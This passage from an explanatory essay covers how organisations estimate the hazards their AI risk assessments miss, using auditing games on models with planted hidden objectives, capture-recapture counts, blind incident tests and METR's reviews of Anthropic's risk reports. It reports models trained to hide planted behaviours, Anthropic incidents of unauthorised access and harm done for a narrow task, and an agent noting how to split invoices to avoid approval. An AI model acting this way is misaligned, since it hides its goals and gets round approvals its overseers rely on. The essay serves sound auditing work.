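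Four teams then searched the model for worrying behaviour without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, tried prompts designed to expose odd behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns that people can interpret.

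Four teams and one model are too few to give a general success rate, or to separate the effect of access from that of skill. Planting the objective also left documents in the training data that described the graders' flaws, and a fault that arises by accident would not usually come with a written explanation. The failed team's result is the most relevant to the invoice company, because a business that rents a model has roughly the same access as that team had.

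AI systems can now search for planted behaviours, so researchers can repeat such tests many times. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours, some subtle and some obvious, in 56 language models and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI investigator then examined the models with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other AI models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation.

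Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against disclosing the behaviour made auditing harder. A high score on one kind of planted fault is therefore weak evidence that the process will find another kind.

The invoice company can run a simpler version without training a model. Somebody outside the assessment team plants ten faults in the test copy, such as giving the agent permission to delete supplier records, or sending the bank's rejection notices to a folder that nobody reads. The assessors then do their usual analysis without knowing what has changed. Suppose they find four of the ten planted faults and 12 real hazards. If real hazards are as easy to find as planted ones, the team has found about 40% of them,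 so there are about 30 in total and the team has missed about 18.

Planting ten faults gives only a rough estimate of the success rate, and the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 12% to 74%. The test also covers only faults that the person planting them can think of, so it will not reveal a blind spot shared by everyone at the company.

### Comparing two independent lists

Two teams can estimate how many hazards they have both missed, without planting any. Suppose they analyse the invoice agent separately. Team A finds 20 hazards, team B finds 15, and six appear on both lists.

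Team B found six of team A's 20 hazards, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the hazards, its 15 are 30% of the total, which must be about 50. In general,

estimated total = (team A's hazards × team B's hazards) ÷ shared hazards = (20 × 15) ÷ 6 = 50

Of the 29 different hazards on the two lists, only team A found 14, only team B found nine, and both teams found six. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that these three counts are enough to estimate how many hazards are still missing. Multiplying 14 by nine and dividing by six gives an estimate of about 21. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture, because they use it to estimate animal populations from the share of marked animals that they catch a second time.

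With so few shared hazards, chance has a large effect on the estimate. One more match would lower it to 43, and one fewer would raise it to 60. A small-sample version of the formula gives 47, and a common approximation gives a 95% range of about 35 to 80. The company should conclude that many hazards are probably missing, rather than treat 21 more entries as a target.

The true number is probably higher than the estimate, because the formula treats every hazard as equally easy to find. Suppose there are another 30 hazards that neither team could have seen, perhaps because they depend on how the developer trained the model. One team would still find 20 hazards and the other 15, with six in common, so the estimate would still be 50 when the true total is 80. Smaller differences in difficulty also lower the estimate, since both teams will tend to find the easy hazards and miss the hard ones.

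Shared training has a similar effect. If both teams took the same course and started from the same published list, they might think alike and have ten hazards in common instead of six. The estimate would then fall to 30, suggesting that only five were missing.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. If the teams describe two of the shared hazards so differently that nobody matches them, the count of shared hazards falls to four and the estimate rises to 75. False entries also inflate it, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows for a case in which one list is complete and correct. In the company's case, if five of team B's 15 entries are not real hazards and none of those five is on team A's list, the estimate should be 33 instead of 50. The company should therefore settle which entries are real and which ones match before calculating the estimate.

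Software engineers have used the method for decades to decide whether to keep inspecting a document. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* describes experiments by Briand and colleagues in which professionals inspected four requirements documents. The experimenters had put 15 to 29 known defects back into each document, so they could compare the estimates with the true number.

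Using more teams makes better statistical models possible. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) distinguishes four models, based on whether some faults are harder to find than others and whether the searchers differ in skill. The two-team formula allows for differences in skill but not for some hazards being harder to find. Models that allow for both need more data, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates. Four separate analyses would be a lot of work for one accounts department, though a developer could manage them.

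Team B should write its own list before it sees team A's, even though checking team A's list would be quicker. *VADE* (2026) tested how well checking works on 133 defects in financial and legal analyses. All of them had come to light when a second worker derived the answer from the evidence without seeing the original analysis. An inspector who was given both the evidence and the flawed analysis found 57% of the defects and missed 42 (32%) entirely. Correcting 29 of those 42 had changed the analysis's main conclusion. The comparison somewhat favours independent work, because it includes only defects that independent work had caught.

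### Testing the process on past surprises

The company can also take ten incidents or near misses it didn't expect and ask whether its process would have listed them beforehand. People tend to answer yes too readily. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, with several possible outcomes. Those told that a particular outcome had happened judged it more likely than those who weren't told how the war ended, and were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had influenced them.

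The assessors in the test should therefore not know what happened. Somebody gives people from another department a description of the system as it stood a month before each incident, and they carry out the usual analysis. They also receive a few descriptions from uneventful months, so that they can't assume an incident followed every one. Another person then compares their lists with the real incidents. An entry such as "Agent makes an error" is too vague to count as a match. A language model is a poor assessor if its training data included news reports of the incident.

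A HAZOP would probably have listed the overwriting of 40 suppliers' bank details at the invoice company, since participants consider what happens if the agent changes too many records. It might well have missed the note about splitting invoices to avoid approval, because nobody had included "writes notes for later use" among the agent's actions. The company can add that action to its diagram, but catching the same incident afterwards does not show that the process has improved. It should leave five of the ten incidents out of the revision and test the revised process on those.

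Whether Anthropic's 2026 incidents count as foreseen depends on the matching rule. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes them to a failure of operational security and two problems with the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It says earlier system cards had described both model problems. A lenient scorer would therefore count the incidents as foreseen, while a strict one would look for an earlier scenario in which a model believes it is in a simulation but somebody has connected it to the real internet by mistake.

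### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

People inside a company share its assumptions, so an outside reviewer may notice what they all miss. In October 2026 METR published its review of the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Its argument included the claims that undetected severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally was very unlikely, and that its threat modelling, meaning its list of ways things could go wrong, was sufficient.

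In the review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

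A reader who saw only a rating of "low" would not know whether it depends on what the models cannot yet do. If it does, the conclusion becomes weaker with each more capable model, even if the methods and the rating stay the same.

METR (2026) had raised a similar concern in March, in its review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. However, it knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and inferred that more might remain undetected. METR also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, though such a record is better evidence against common failures than against rare ones.

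Preparing for a review can uncover incidents. Anthropic came across the transcripts containing its fourth incident of unauthorised access while assembling material for METR.

### Independence

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, but it has no veto under newer terms. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

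Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

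Reviewers might be lenient with friends, though METR's published criticism is some evidence against that. For outlier risks, shared blind spots may be the bigger problem. Like two hazard teams that took the same course, researchers from the same circle may agree because they have learned to worry about the same things. A developer could add a reviewer from aviation or insurance, who would know less about AI but would ask different questions. The invoice company could ask its external auditor to write a list of hazards before reading the register.

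### Publishing the evidence

Outsiders can check a reviewer's judgement only if they can see the evidence behind it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to prove or disprove. She argues that investigators should instead form hypotheses about the risks and look for evidence, as scientists do.

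She gives three reasons for publishing it. Competitors could copy a safety method that works, which is hard to arrange privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, could contribute. Readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. The second reason matters most for unimagined risks, because someone from another field may recognise a pattern that the company and its reviewer haven't considered.

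Anthropic objects that some information would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes instead to give evaluators deep access and let them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed the weakness of this arrangement. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

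*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what redaction can hide from readers. In its public risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the real figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

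Another objection is security, since a published description of a weak safeguard can help an attacker. Sharing secrets only with a reviewer is also risky because the reviewer becomes a target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public AI models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

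These objections are strongest for training methods and unfixed weaknesses. They are much weaker for the number of planted faults that a company's assessors missed, or for a near miss whose cause the company has since removed. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. When evidence has to stay secret, the reviewer can at least say which conclusions depend on it, as METR did in November. The invoice company could share its near misses with other firms that rent the model but keep its payment limits secret.

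### Signs that the process has become paperwork

A manager can check for some warning signs in an afternoon. One is a register that gains no entries between reviews while the incident log keeps growing. If about 9% of the company's incidents are of a new type, the chance of seeing no new type in 50 incidents is below 1%, so a register that is unchanged after 50 incidents suggests that nobody is comparing it with the log.

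Another warning sign is that different products have the same list of risks. An invoice agent and a tool that screens job applicants may share a few hazards if they run on the same model, but the agent can send money and the screening tool can reject people. The manager can cover the product names and ask a colleague to match each register to its product. If the colleague can't, somebody has probably copied one register from the other.

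The manager can also ask each owner what the company did differently because of an entry. The misdirected-payments entry, for example, led to a limit on daily batches and a phone call to the bank. A decision to accept a risk also counts if somebody compared the cost of a precaution with the possible loss. If after a year no owner can name a test, limit, delay or refusal that came from an entry, the company could cancel the next review meeting and use the time to plant ten faults.
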